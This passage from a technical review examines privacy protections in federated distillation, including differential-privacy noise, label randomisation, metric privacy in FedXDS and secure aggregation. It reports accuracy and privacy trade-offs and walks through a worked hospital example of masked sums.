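Shi and colleagues protected clients with DP-SGD, which limits the length of each example's gradient during local training and then adds Gaussian noise to the update. The table gives results for DS-FL on CIFAR-10 at α = 10. The attack used other clients' models for comparison and again wrongly flagged 1% of non-members.

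| Noise multiplier | ε | Accuracy | Training records found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 59.1% | 15.8% |
| 0.1 | over 10,000 | 48.7% | 2.9% |
| 0.5 | over 2,000 | 28.5% | 1.5% |
| 1.0 | 231 | 21.3% | 1.3% |

Adding a little noise stopped most of the attack and lowered accuracy by ten points, but the formal privacy guarantee at that setting is meaningless. Even the strongest noise left ε at 231, which allows the protected data to change the probability of an output by a factor of about 10^100, and accuracy was then only about twice that of guessing. Shi and colleagues fixed the limit on gradient length at 10. Because the noise is proportional to this limit, a lower one might have preserved more accuracy.

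Noise meant to protect single records isn't designed to hide a client's class mix, which depends on thousands of records. In this test, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the inferred and true mix rose from 0.03 without noise to 0.10 with the most noise, well below the 0.42 for random guesses. But at α = 10 the classes are almost balanced, so guessing 10% for each would give about 0.05 on average, which is closer to the true mix than the inference with the most noise. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a server could infer a skewed mix despite the noise.

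FedCT lost one to five points of accuracy across the five datasets when Abourayya and colleagues randomly changed some of the labels that clients sent, at a stated ε of 0.1. FedAvg with noise at the same stated ε lost 9 to 20 points. Random changes to a few clients' labels often leave the majority vote unchanged, which helps when all clients hold similar data, as they did here. If only one client can label an image correctly, the vote doesn't protect that client's label from random changes.

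The stated ε is also less reliable than it looks. The amount of noise depends on how many labels could change if one training record changed. Abourayya and colleagues tried 100 altered datasets, and the largest change was about 3,000 labels. An untested record could have a larger effect, especially if it is unusual. With their worst-case figure of 50,000, the same noise gives an ε of 1.67.

The membership attack on the noisy version of FedAvg had an ROC-AUC between 0.62 and 0.71. If ε = 0.1 covered everything the attacker saw, no such attack could score much above 0.525. One possible explanation is that the stated ε applies only to a single round. Privacy loss adds up across rounds, and training could last up to 20,000 of them.

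Noise can also protect shared data. *FedXDS* (Hoefler, Mueller and Samek, 2026) uses it to return to Zhao and colleagues' original idea of sharing data. Each client uses a partly trained model to find the pixels in its images that matter most to the model's prediction. It removes the other pixels, adds Gaussian noise and shares the result with the image's label. All clients then train on the pooled images as well as their own. On CIFAR-10 with ten clients at α = 0.1, this reached 83.5% accuracy at ε = 20 and 80.1% at ε = 5, compared with 72.9% for FedAvg. In the paper's attack tests, removing pixels before adding noise protected the images better than adding the same noise to whole images.

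However, their ε has a different meaning, because metric privacy permits a factor of e^(ε·d), where d is the distance between two images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and two images differ by 0.1 in each of their 3,072 values, d is about 5.5 and the factor at ε = 5 is about a trillion. The guarantee can hide small details but not which of two clearly different images a client shared. The proof also uses the same selection of pixels for both images, although in practice each image gets its own. The labels have no noise, so they reveal the exact class mix of the shared images. Clients also still send unprotected parameters for averaging.

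Formal privacy guarantees are rare in federated distillation. Of the 51 studies that Freire and colleagues reviewed, only four use differential privacy, and one of those sets no limit on the total privacy loss. The stated values of ε range from 0.5 to 10, and the studies don't consistently report δ or how the loss adds up over rounds. About 30 studies rely on the fact that raw data never leaves the client, but this doesn't rule out the attacks that Shi and colleagues demonstrated.

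### Secure aggregation

A server that adds noise to a vote must first receive the individual votes. Secure aggregation removes this need by letting the server compute a sum without access to the individual numbers. Suppose hospitals A, B and C give "tumour" probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its message and the other subtracts from its own.

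| Hospital | Probability | Secret with A | Secret with B | Secret with C | Message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | – | +5 | −2 | 3.1 |
| B | 0.1 | −5 | – | +7 | 2.1 |
| C | 0.9 | +2 | −7 | – | −4.1 |

The secrets cancel when the server adds the messages, leaving 1.1, so the server can calculate the average of 0.37 without learning that C was the hospital that suspected a tumour. Real protocols use arithmetic that makes each message look random, and they must handle clients that drop out.

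Secure aggregation doesn't limit what the sum or the final model reveals, but it complements differential privacy by reducing the total noise needed. If each of 100 hospitals added enough noise to hide its own vote from the server at ε = 1, the total noise would have a standard deviation of 28 votes. With secure aggregation, the server sees only the total, so each hospital can add a small share of the noise, and the standard deviation falls to 2.8 votes.

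FedAvg and plain averages of predictions need only sums, so they work with secure aggregation. Many methods for handling uneven data need individual clients' models or predictions. FedDF runs each client's model separately, KDIA stores every client's latest parameters, and medians and consensus filters compare individual predictions. In the density-based weighting by Kovalchuk and colleagues, clients upload their predictions with a density model that has one component for each class they hold. This reveals to the server how many classes each client has, and probably which ones.

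That upload isn't essential to the calculation. The combined prediction is a ratio of two sums:

p(x) = Σ_i exp(τ · ℓ_i(x)) · q_i(x) / Σ_i exp(τ · ℓ_i(x))

Each client can calculate its log-density ℓ_i(x) from its own density model. It could then send its terms of both sums through secure aggregation, which would give the server the same combined prediction without revealing any client's density model, weight or probabilities. The terms can differ enormously in size, so the clients would have to agree on a scale that the protocol can handle.

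The same approach works whenever a client can judge its own reliability. It would work for FedCC's "unknown" answers and for Selective-FD's client filter, where an abstaining client could send zeros. Methods that judge clients by comparing them with one another, such as CRAD's consensus filter, would need more complex cryptography. The server would also have to trust the clients' judgements, because it couldn't see if a client claimed a very high density for every image.

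Even then, a sum hides a client's prediction only if other clients contribute to it. When 99 hospitals abstain and C alone recognises a tumour, the total is C's own prediction. The server may not know which hospital sent it, but in a small federation with one cancer centre it could easily guess. Requiring a minimum number of contributors would protect C, but it would also mean discarding the images that only C can label.
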